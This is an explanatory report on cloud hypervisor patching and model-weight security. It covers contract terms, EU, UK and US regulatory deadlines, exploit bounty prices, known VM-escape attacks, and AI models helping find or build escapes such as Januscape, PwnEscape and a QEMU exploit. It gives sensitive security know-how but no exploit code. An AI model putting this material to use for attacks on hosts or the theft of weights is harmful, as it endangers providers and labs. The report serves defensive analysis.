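Answers to a security questionnaire are a weaker basis for a claim. AWS's *CSA Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire*, a set of standard answers for customers, mentions plans for carrying out new security directives within "designated timeframes", but doesn't give the timeframes. Under AWS's customer agreement, neither side is bound by extra terms in a response to a questionnaire, and the agreement overrides earlier promises, including spoken ones. If a sales engineer assures a lab that AWS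 patches critical flaws within a week, the lab needs to get that promise into the contract.

### What a frontier lab could negotiate

Providers vary their security terms for some customers. For example, an amendment on Law Insider commits AWS to a separate set of security standards for GovCloud, its cloud for US government work. But a bigger contract doesn't always include a stronger promise. An AWS enterprise agreement on Law Insider adds the words "as determined by AWS" to the usual clause about "reasonable and appropriate measures", which could be read as letting AWS judge its own performance.

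Frontier labs have more bargaining power than almost any other cloud customer. In November 2025, OpenAI announced a $38 billion, seven-year agreement with AWS, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. By then, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, which was also helping to develop Amazon's Trainium chips and using a large AWS cluster called Project Rainier. These announcements didn't include patching terms, so any account of what the labs obtained on patching is inference.

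Customers of this size can very likely get dedicated hosts for their key services and regular meetings with the provider's security engineers. A lab that helps design a chip probably learns a good deal about its firmware. A provider that owns part of a lab loses money if somebody steals the lab's models, so it has a reason beyond fees to care about the security of the lab's hosts.

The lab's threat to leave isn't very credible, however. Large clusters are scarce, and software tuned for Trainium needs substantial work to run well on another company's chips. A lab won't abandon a training run because a patch is a week late. The provider also uses much the same hypervisor for many other customers, so it can't easily run a separate patching programme for one of them. It could offer to patch the lab's hosts first, but then the lab would be the first to suffer from a faulty update.

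Embargoes limit what even the largest customer can learn about a flaw before it becomes public. If a contract required immediate disclosure of every serious flaw, the provider would have to break embargoes and might lose its place on a predisclosure list such as Xen's.

Using several clouds gives a lab more bargaining power, but it can weaken the lab's security. If a lab serves the same model from three clouds, an attacker needs to get into only one, so the slowest provider to patch determines how long the weights are exposed. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, which is harder across three companies' data centres. They also recommended confidential computing to protect weights in use, though few AI machines offer it.

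A lab's own safety policy can require it to ask its cloud providers about patching. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment. A lab with such a rule needs evidence about its providers' hosts, and a clean SOC 2 report provides only part of that evidence.

The most realistic thing for a lab to negotiate is probably a report after a flaw becomes public. The provider would have, say, ten days to tell the lab when it patched the first and last of the hosts the lab was using. This wouldn't break an embargo or force the provider to rush an update. At least at AWS, the records should already exist, because its sovereign-cloud standards commit it to logging and documenting changes to its network, a term that includes its servers. The report would come too late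 to prevent an attack, but it would give the lab $t_{\text{patch}}$ for its own hosts, a date it could use to decide which keys to replace.

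## What regulated customers can demand

Like AI labs, banks and government agencies can't patch a cloud provider's hosts, but they have the support of laws and regulators. The EU and the UK now supervise the largest providers directly, and the US government sets time limits for fixing flaws in the cloud services its agencies use. A search found no case in which these powers made a provider patch a hypervisor sooner, but they do entitle some customers to much better evidence than an AI lab gets.

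| Regime | Customers it protects | Time limit for fixing host flaws | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | None in days | The firms' auditors and EU supervisors |
| UK critical third parties regime | Financial firms | None in days | UK regulators, plus affected firms after an incident |
| FedRAMP, older rules | US federal agencies | 30 days for critical and high risks | The agencies, monthly |
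| FedRAMP, 2026 rules | US federal agencies | From 12 hours upwards, as targets | The agencies, at least monthly |
| EGI, a research computing federation | Researchers who use its sites | 15 July 2026 for Januscape | EGI's security team |

### Compulsory clauses for European banks

Since 17 January 2025, DORA has required financial firms to put certain clauses into their contracts with technology suppliers, including cloud providers. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the clauses cover incident notification, disaster recovery, subcontracting, termination, cooperation with regulators, and rights to audit and inspect. If a service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in penetration tests that imitate real attackers.

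DORA requires every bank in the EU to ask its cloud provider for an audit right. A provider can easily turn down one bank, but if it refused them all it would lose the whole EU banking market. DORA's list of contract clauses doesn't include a deadline for patching, but a bank with an audit right can at least ask to see the records of when AWS patched the hosts the bank uses.

Firms have been slow to get the required clauses into their contracts. In October 2026 Malta's financial regulator reported that some firms had included only some of the required wording, and that in some cases there was no formal contract, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026). ECUC (2024), a coalition of European financial firms that use the cloud, had complained of "a large gap between reality and the envisaged objectives" in the rules on a provider's own subcontractors. American banks have a voluntary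 21-page reference document on cloud contracts, which covers audits and notification (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

### Direct oversight in the EU

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee critical suppliers themselves. They designated 19 on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Pinsent Masons identifies the cloud providers among them as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP. The list reproduced by PwC Legal also includes IBM, but not CoreWeave. The authorities started from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, where a company that rents GPUs mostly to AI labs would rarely appear.

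PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority leads oversight of all 19. The authority can request information, investigate and inspect premises. It can then make recommendations, and DORA gives the provider 60 days to accept each one or explain why it won't. By the end of 2025, the authorities had set up joint examination teams and drafted plans for 2026. A search turned up no published findings about any provider, so outsiders don't know whether the teams have examined host patching.

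A European Central Bank contributor to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) wrote that DORA had helped supervisors better understand banks' dependence on a few cloud companies. This is useful, but supervisors can know which banks rely on AWS without knowing how quickly AWS patches.

European supervisors may also struggle to oversee the people who patch the hypervisor. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would have over American cloud companies. For instance, the designated Amazon company is a European subsidiary, while the hypervisor's engineers may well work for the parent.

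Even inspections in London take weeks to arrange. Under an agreement with UK regulators, EU authorities typically give them three to six weeks' notice and need the provider's consent, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. Google's bulletin on Januscape, the KVM escape flaw of July 2026, appeared 17 days after the public fix. Inspectors who gave three weeks' notice on the day of the fix would have arrived after the bulletin, though they could still have examined the records.

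### The UK's critical third parties

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored the financial sector's reliance on cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Parliament created the power to supervise these providers in 2023, and the Treasury first used it in July 2026. It designated four companies, the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). More designations may follow.

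The four must now test themselves against disruptive scenarios, assess their own compliance, and report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. The regulators can also commission a review by outside experts, known as a skilled-person review. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists these duties, which don't include a deadline for patching.

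The designations took effect on 13 July, a week after Google wrote that it "is deploying" the Januscape fix. The regulators could have asked Google when it would finish, and whether British banks' machines were on unpatched hosts. If they did ask, neither they nor Google has published the answer.

Both regimes are mainly about keeping banks running. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major incidents at EU financial firms in 2025. About 29 per cent began with a supplier, and about 10 per cent were cybersecurity incidents. A host that stays vulnerable for a month without a known attack wouldn't appear in those figures, but a reboot that took down a payment service might. A provider that expects supervisors to count outages therefore has a reason to delay disruptive patches, as it does when it owes customers credits for downtime.

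### Audits that banks share

Some banks inspect providers together to share the cost. AWS announced that the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a not-for-profit association of regulated financial institutions, carried out its fifth annual audit of AWS for 2023 and another for 2024. ABBL's *DORA* (2026) describes a joint audit that Luxembourg banks ran on a critical technology supplier under DORA. In London, WCIT (2025), a City livery company for information technologists, worked with the accountancy firm Grant Thornton on an audit for British and global banks. WCIT called this the first pooled audit of cloud providers, which is hard to reconcile with the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group's annual audits of AWS.

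A pooled audit is probably the best chance banks have of learning how quickly a cloud provider patches. Banks that commission their own audit can presumably choose some of the questions, unlike customers who rely on a SOC 2 report. For example, they could ask when the provider patched its first and last hosts against Januscape. An annual audit would produce those dates months late, but a provider that knows customers will check might patch faster next time. A search found no published results from these audits, so it is unknown whether this has ever happened.

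AI labs could copy this method and audit their cloud providers jointly. A handful of labs rent from the same few providers, so each provider could open its records once instead of several times. Every participating lab would first need to negotiate an audit right into its contract, because labs have no legal equivalent of the right DORA gives banks. The labs would also have to agree on how to handle what they learned about one another's machines.

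### FedRAMP's time limits

The older rules of FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, required a provider to fix critical and high risks within 30 days of discovery, moderate risks within 90 and low risks within 180. When a fix depended on another company, as with processor microcode, the provider could keep the risk open if it checked with that company at least once a month. It still had to reduce a high risk to a moderate one by other means within 30 days.

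FedRAMP proposed a replacement in August 2025 and tested it on existing services from February to May 2026. On 10 June, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix flaws within 3 to 60 days, depending on the risk. That order binds contractors only if their contracts require it (Inside Privacy, *CISA releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*). But FedRAMP (2026) responded by bringing its timetable forward by almost six months. Every certified service must follow the new rules from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that still don't after 7 March 2027.

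The new time limits depend on the provider's judgement of three things: whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the flaw, whether an attack could arrive over the internet, and how badly it could harm agencies, on a scale from N1 to N5. An escape from a virtual machine would probably rate N5, the level for a debilitating effect on more than one agency. The attacker starts inside the virtual machine, so a provider would probably class the flaw as not reachable from the internet.

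The table applies FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) to such a flaw. It adds together the time allowed for evaluating the flaw and the time allowed for reducing the risk afterwards.

| Certification class | If exploitation is likely | If exploitation is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| D (strictest) | 2 + 1 = 3 days | 2 + 8 = 10 days |
| C (moderate) | 5 + 4 = 9 days | 5 + 16 = 21 days |
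| B (low) | 7 + 8 = 15 days | 7 + 32 = 39 days |

Three days would be very fast for a hypervisor fix, but the rules say only that providers "should" meet the time limits, and use "must" for other duties. FedRAMP's June notice nevertheless calls the limits "maximum timeframes", so a provider that routinely misses them may be risking its certification.

A provider can also meet the first limit without patching, since it only has to lower the flaw's rating. With a flaw like Januscape, it might switch off nested virtualization on some hosts and lower the rating to N4. In Class D, the later limits for this kind of flaw are 8 days at N4, 16 days at N3 and 96 days at N2. A host could therefore run without the patch for about three months and stay within the rules.

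### What agencies get to see

The reporting rules are stricter. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), providers must report to agencies at least monthly. For each flaw, they must state when it was detected, when they finished evaluating it, when each reduction in its rating occurred, and whether the fix is overdue. If a provider hasn't fully dealt with a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or doesn't expect to, it must label the flaw "accepted" and explain why.

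An agency can use these dates to estimate how long a flaw stayed open after the provider learned of it. It may not be able to do this for the specific hosts it uses, because providers can report on affected machines as a group.

Class D providers should also treat a serious, exploitable flaw as a reportable incident until they have reduced the risk, even if the flaw can't be exploited over the internet. An agency might therefore get a warning about an unpatched hypervisor that nobody is known to have attacked. The large clouds don't promise labs this warning in their standard contracts.

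A lab can try to benefit from this paperwork by asking a provider that has finished patching for the dates it reported to agencies. The rules allow providers to share information about a flaw with "other parties" if this is unlikely to lead to exploitation. The provider might still refuse, since FedRAMP has separate rules on sharing the reports, but for a certified service it could not easily claim to have no record of the dates. The dates would help only if they covered the fleet that includes the lab's hosts.

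It is too early to know whether the new rules speed up fixes. FedRAMP announced on 10 November 2026 that it would ask providers in its next contact test how far they had got in adopting the rules.

### Orders to patch within days

The US government can also demand much faster action in an emergency. On the evening of 25 February 2026, FedRAMP told every listed cloud provider to update any affected Cisco networking systems and report back by 5 p.m. on 27 February (*Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems*, 2026). On 23 April, FedRAMP (2026) gave providers until the end of the next day to update certain Cisco firewalls that showed no sign of compromise. They then had until 29 April to unplug the firewalls, because a reboot wouldn't remove the malware.

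These orders show that a government can give a cloud provider one or two days to address a named flaw. They covered network equipment, and the same deadline would be harder to meet for a hypervisor if the fix required rebooting every host. The notices don't include how many providers finished on time.

FedRAMP found that its messages about an earlier Cisco emergency had "systematically failed" to reach providers because of neglected inboxes and ticketing systems. It then required providers to have a working contact address and began testing them every quarter. In March 2026, before penalties applied, 80 per cent responded, according to FedRAMP's *Testing readiness unpacking the security inbox results* (2026). In July, when a provider could lose its certification for ignoring the test, 99 per cent responded. FedRAMP (2026) publicly named the ten services that hadn't answered, none of which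 was a large general-purpose cloud.

This is the clearest sign in any of the regimes that a penalty changes what providers do, though FedRAMP's repeated reminders in July and the providers' earlier practice may also have contributed. And answering an email is far easier than patching a fleet of servers.

### A research federation's deadline for Januscape

EGI links computing centres that serve European researchers. On 7 July 2026, the day after Kim published the Januscape hypervisor flaw, EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) told the centres to patch, apply a workaround or disable the affected services by 00:00 UTC on 15 July. Centres that failed to act or to answer EGI's security team risked suspension.

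Only some Linux distributions had a fixed kernel when EGI set this deadline. EGI could still set a firm date because it let sites turn off nested virtualization instead of patching. A lab's contract could similarly require the provider, by a fixed date, to patch the host, block the attack some other way or take the host out of service. The alternatives to patching answer the providers' reasonable objection that they can't install a fix before it exists.

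The deadline fell 26 days after the fix entered the main Linux kernel, so it didn't protect against an attacker who had been studying public code changes since June. A search found no record of how many sites complied or whether EGI suspended any. The threat of suspension was still believable, because a federation can do without one site for a few weeks. A lab whose training run fills a provider's cluster can't suspend that provider so easily.

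### What an AI lab can use

An AI lab has none of these powers unless it is also a regulated financial firm. It can still benefit when a provider patches faster to satisfy a bank or an agency, if the lab's machines are in the same fleet. The small general-purpose machines that hold a lab's keys are the most likely to be in that fleet, and training clusters are less likely to be. UK oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The specialist GPU clouds mostly fall outside both financial regimes.

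A lab that sells its models to European banks has a better argument for demanding commitments from its cloud provider. The banks must put DORA's clauses, including the ones on audits and subcontractors, into their contracts with the lab. If the lab runs the model on rented hosts, it will need matching promises from the provider, and it can cite the banks' legal duties when it asks. AWS, Google and Microsoft already accept such terms from banks, so they can't easily call them unworkable.

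Current laws on frontier AI put duties on labs but give them no rights over their cloud providers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. A lab can cite these duties in a negotiation, but neither law lets it inspect a rented host or demand a patching date. DORA specifies what banks must obtain from their providers, but neither AI law does this for labs, so a provider that refuses one lab's terms has no reason to expect the next lab to insist on the same ones.

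Financial supervisors may soon take an interest in the labs themselves. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers would probably come under DORA's direct oversight. In the UK, a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI providers as well as cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, but the first four companies were all designated for their cloud services. Designation would bring a lab more inspections and paperwork, but it would also put the lab and its cloud provider under the same supervisor, who could ask the provider for the patching dates that the lab can't get.

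## Exploit prices, bounties and known attacks

A slow patch does more harm if attackers already have a working hypervisor escape. Nobody knows how many people have one, but several companies publish what they pay for escapes, and security firms occasionally catch an attacker using one. Most of this evidence dates from when building an escape took a rare expert, before AI models began doing much of that work in 2026.

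### What an escape earns

In Google's kvmCTF contest, researchers attack a KVM host in a lab from the single guest running on it. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) set the reward for a full escape at $250,000. Writing to any host memory address the attacker chooses earns $100,000, reading from one earns $50,000, and crashing the host earns $20,000. Kim received the $250,000 reward for Januscape, according to Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026).

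Google Cloud has a separate bounty for flaws in its live services. It paid $151,515 for L1TF Reloaded, its first award at the highest tier, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*.

The web-hosting company Vercel runs customers' untrusted code in small virtual machines called Sandboxes. In August, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could escape from one within two weeks. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo won $50,000, the maximum for a single report, for a Linux flaw later named PwnEscape.

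Other prices come from Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, and from brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. *Journey to Freedom* (Bayet and Pujos, 2025) describes an escape from VirtualBox, a desktop hypervisor, that won the pair $90,000 at Pwn2Own. In 2019, the broker Zerodium advertised up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V.

| Buyer | Date | Target | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
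| Zerodium | 2019 | ESXi or Hyper-V | Up to $500,000 |
| Microsoft | Since 2017 | Hyper-V | Up to $250,000 |
| Google (kvmCTF) | Since June 2024 | KVM | Up to $250,000, paid for Januscape |
| Google Cloud | 2025 | Data leak between guests on its own hosts | $151,515 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin | May 2025 | ESXi | $150,000 |
| Pwn2Own Vancouver | 2024 | VirtualBox | $90,000 |
| Vercel | August 2026 | Vercel Sandbox | $50,000 |

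These prices are only a rough guide to how hard an escape is. PwnEscape earned a fifth as much as Januscape, though both could give an attacker control of a host. The difference comes largely from the buyers' rules. PwnEscape is in the host kernel's networking code, and kvmCTF pays only for flaws in KVM itself. It also excludes flaws that start in QEMU, according to Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor*.

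A high price can also mean that many people want an escape, rather than that few can build one. Bounties and brokers' offers also serve different purposes, since a company pays a bounty to get a flaw fixed, while a broker's customers want the flaw to stay secret so that their exploit keeps working.

When Vercel announced the $50,000 award, one engineer objected, without giving evidence, that the flaw would fetch $1 million "in the underground". At that price, a researcher who cared only about money would earn more on average by selling to criminals if the chance of getting the money was above 5 per cent. For the sale to beat Google's $250,000, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent. Larger bounties therefore probably keep some flaws away from attackers.

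High exploit prices don't protect a frontier lab from a determined buyer. Even $1 million is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, so a government that wanted the weights could easily afford a hypervisor escape. Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, suggested a fund to reward people who report flaws that affect every large cloud and AI lab. Labs would have good reason to contribute, because they can't patch the hosts themselves and need the cloud providers to learn of the flaws.

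### When Google learns about a kvmCTF flaw

The rules of kvmCTF are meant to keep Google from getting an early warning of vulnerabilities, which a lab on Google Cloud might have hoped for. A contestant proves that an exploit works by capturing a "flag", a secret stored on the host, and shares the details only after the Linux developers have released a fix. Google says the wait ensures that it gets the details at the same time as the rest of the open-source community.

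In Google's kernelCTF, a similar contest for the Linux kernel, contestants first send the flag and a hash of the exploit file, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file's contents. After the fix comes out, they send the file, and Google can check it against the hash.

Google may still know more than an ordinary tenant. When someone captures a flag, the contest's staff presumably learn that somebody can escape from KVM, but not how. Some Google employees also help maintain KVM, and one of them received the first report of the flaw that Amazon's engineers found in March 2026.

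If merging a fix into the main Linux kernel counts as releasing it, the rules allowed Google to receive Kim's full Januscape exploit up to 17 days before the flaw became public.

### Attacks that somebody caught

Attackers have used guest-to-host escapes against VMware's ESXi, which many companies run on their own servers. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws (CVE-2025-22224, CVE-2025-22225 and CVE-2025-22226) and said it had information that attackers were already using them. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights in a guest take over the host.

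In January 2026 the security company Huntress described a set of tools, found during a recent break-in, that probably used the same three flaws. A folder name in the tools contained a date in February 2024, so the attackers may have had a working escape for about a year before Broadcom's customers could patch the flaws.

The Hyper-V flaws known to have been used in attacks don't seem to be escapes from a guest. Microsoft listed three as exploited in January 2025, but it described them as letting a program already running on a Windows machine gain full control of that machine. A lab that counts exploited "Hyper-V flaws" without reading the descriptions will overestimate how often attackers break out of virtual machines.

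Many attacks on hypervisors don't exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. Ransomware gangs often steal an administrator's password, log in to the software that manages a company's ESXi hosts, and encrypt the virtual machines from there. An intruder who got into a cloud provider's management systems could do similar damage even if the hypervisor were fully patched.

### Has anyone escaped on a large cloud?

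No hyperscaler appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker escaped from a guest on its production hosts. With L1TF Reloaded, researchers read another guest's key on a Google host but never controlled the host. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported in July no known attacks using Januscape.

The PwnEscape escape happened on bare-metal servers that Vercel rents from AWS and runs with its own hypervisor software. Vercel was therefore responsible for the host kernel, so the escape is not a counterexample, even though the bounty notice described it as going from a small virtual machine to an "EC2 host". AWS said that its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

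On Vercel's live servers, Yibelo's team read only small pieces of host memory, about 32 bytes per network packet, according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the team took full control of a host only on its own lab machines.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no escape has happened. An intruder on the host may leave no trace that a tenant can see, and a provider that finds one may not have to announce it. Let $p$ be a lab's initial estimate of the chance that somebody escaped on its provider's hosts in the past year, and $c$ the chance that the public would have heard if so. After a year of silence, the estimate should fall to

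$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

If $p$ and $c$ are both 20 per cent (invented figures), the result is about 17 per cent, so the silence should barely change the lab's estimate. If $c$ were 90 per cent, the result would fall to about 2 per cent. The attackers who used the ESXi tools may have kept their escape secret for a year, which suggests that $c$ can be low.

There are also good reasons to think escapes on large clouds really are rare. An attacker can often get a lab's data more cheaply with a stolen password or a poisoned software package. Each use of an escape risks crashing a host and alerting the provider's engineers, who may then fix the flaw and make the exploit worthless. An attacker with a valuable exploit would probably save it for a valuable target, such as a frontier lab.

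### What AI has changed

In April 2026 the security company Calif published an escape from QEMU that Anthropic's Claude had largely built. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) says the work took about a dozen short prompts. Claude wrote around 1,500 lines of code that could break out of a guest and run commands on the host. It also adapted the exploit to another operating system and worked around several defences without a person giving it the solution.

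The escape works only if QEMU's remote-display server is switched on, which Calif says is the default in most installations without a screen. Google Cloud doesn't use QEMU, so its hosts shouldn't be at risk, but a small GPU cloud's might well be.

Somebody had already reported the flaw, and QEMU's developers had fixed it in version 11.0.0, released a week before Calif's post, but not in the older 10.x versions. Calif doesn't know whether Claude found the flaw by itself or worked backwards from the public fix. If Claude used the fix, providers need to patch faster, but if it found the flaw by itself, attackers may be able to find such flaws before a fix exists.

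In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw the model found in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs and supervises virtual machines. They don't name the product but say that companies use it in production and that it is written in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Even such a monitor has to handle raw memory in places, and the flaw is in one of them. A hostile guest could easily use it to cause a crash. The model tried to turn it into a working escape from the virtual machine but failed.

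On the same day, in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, which AWS wrote in Rust. The flaw might let a guest run code on the host under certain conditions, but only if the operator had turned on an optional feature. AWS said the flaw affected none of its services. It is unclear whether this is the flaw that Anthropic described as still unfixed in its report. The finding is relevant to newer cloud designs that rely on Rust, such as OpenHCL and the Nitro Isolation Engine, though the engine's proofs are meant to catch mistakes that Rust alone would miss.

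PwnEscape is the strongest case so far. Clubic reports that Yibelo's team found it in three days with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while people directed the search and checked the results. The flaw had been in Linux since 2008. The team spent less than $700 on the model, about a seventieth of the reward.

That figure probably understates the real cost, because it leaves out the researchers' time and perhaps searches that found nothing. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues report that the run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but the whole search of a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000, which is still much less than $250,000.

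Yibelo also ran his full escape from Firecracker without one of its normal defences, the "jailer", a companion program that restricts what Firecracker can do on the host. AWS calls the jailer "a second line of defense" in *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a bulletin about a flaw in the jailer itself. The jailer would have made his exploit less powerful, but it relies on the host kernel, which is where PwnEscape is, so a better exploit might get past it. A lab that runs its agents in Firecracker on bare metal is in the same position as Vercel and has to patch the host kernel itself.

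Old flaws may keep surfacing for some time. Responding to Januscape, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* that AI tools would uncover more flaws 10 or 15 years old over the following 12 to 18 months. PwnEscape, an even older flaw, became public about three months later.

### From a fix to an exploit

AI may also help attackers build exploits from published fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded.

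None of those exploits was an escape from a virtual machine, and the success rate doesn't show how long each one took. The report says only that the model has written exploits in hours that experts thought would take them weeks. The model was also much less successful against some targets. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them.

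Attackers who build exploits faster can greatly lengthen the exposure window. A host patched 17 days after a public fix is safe from an attacker who needs three weeks to build an exploit. If AI cuts that time to two days, the same host is exposed for 15 days.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that only make an attack tedious, because a model doesn't tire of tedious steps. Defences that block an attack outright should hold up better. By this reasoning, a lab should trust a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory more than a sandbox that takes an expert a few weeks to escape.

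### Whether defenders can keep up

Providers can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Carlini and colleagues argue that the models will eventually favour defenders, as fuzzing tools did despite early fears that they would mostly help attackers. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers to give them a head start. The Firecracker flaw is a small success for this approach, since AWS had a fix ready when it announced the problem.

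Defenders' head start may be short. Vercel warned in August that the advantage "won't last forever", and within weeks Yibelo's team had found PwnEscape with a different company's model. Yibelo reported it to Vercel, but an attacker could have found it the same way and kept it secret.

Defenders also have to get the flaws they find patched, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. When Anthropic published its report, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people checked the most serious reports by hand to avoid swamping the developers.

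A fix takes time to reach the hosts. The Linux developers accepted the PwnEscape fix on 8 October and merged it into the main kernel on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. At the end of the month, SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on their own fixes, iTnews reported. The hosting company Netcup began rebooting its servers, and its competitor Hetzner installed a temporary filter. Gerke adds that the developer responsible for the fix called it an additional safeguard, with a more thorough check still to come.

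OVHcloud, a large European provider that uses KVM, has published an unusually frank account of how it patched Januscape, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026). The company says it received an alert on 7 July, the day after the flaw became public, and then patched tens of thousands of hosts, running about a million virtual machines, in a week. In its own tests, the published attack crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes.

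OVHcloud ruled out live patching because allowing it would have weakened the hosts' other protections. It also ruled out turning off nested virtualization because its live migration depends on it. A better AI model wouldn't have removed either constraint.

But AI could have helped OVHcloud start earlier. The Januscape fix, with its revealing description, had been public for 18 days when the alert arrived. A provider could have a model read every public kernel change and flag likely security fixes, as an attacker might. If OVHcloud had done this and started work on 19 June, it could have protected its hosts within a week, ten days before Kim published his attack.
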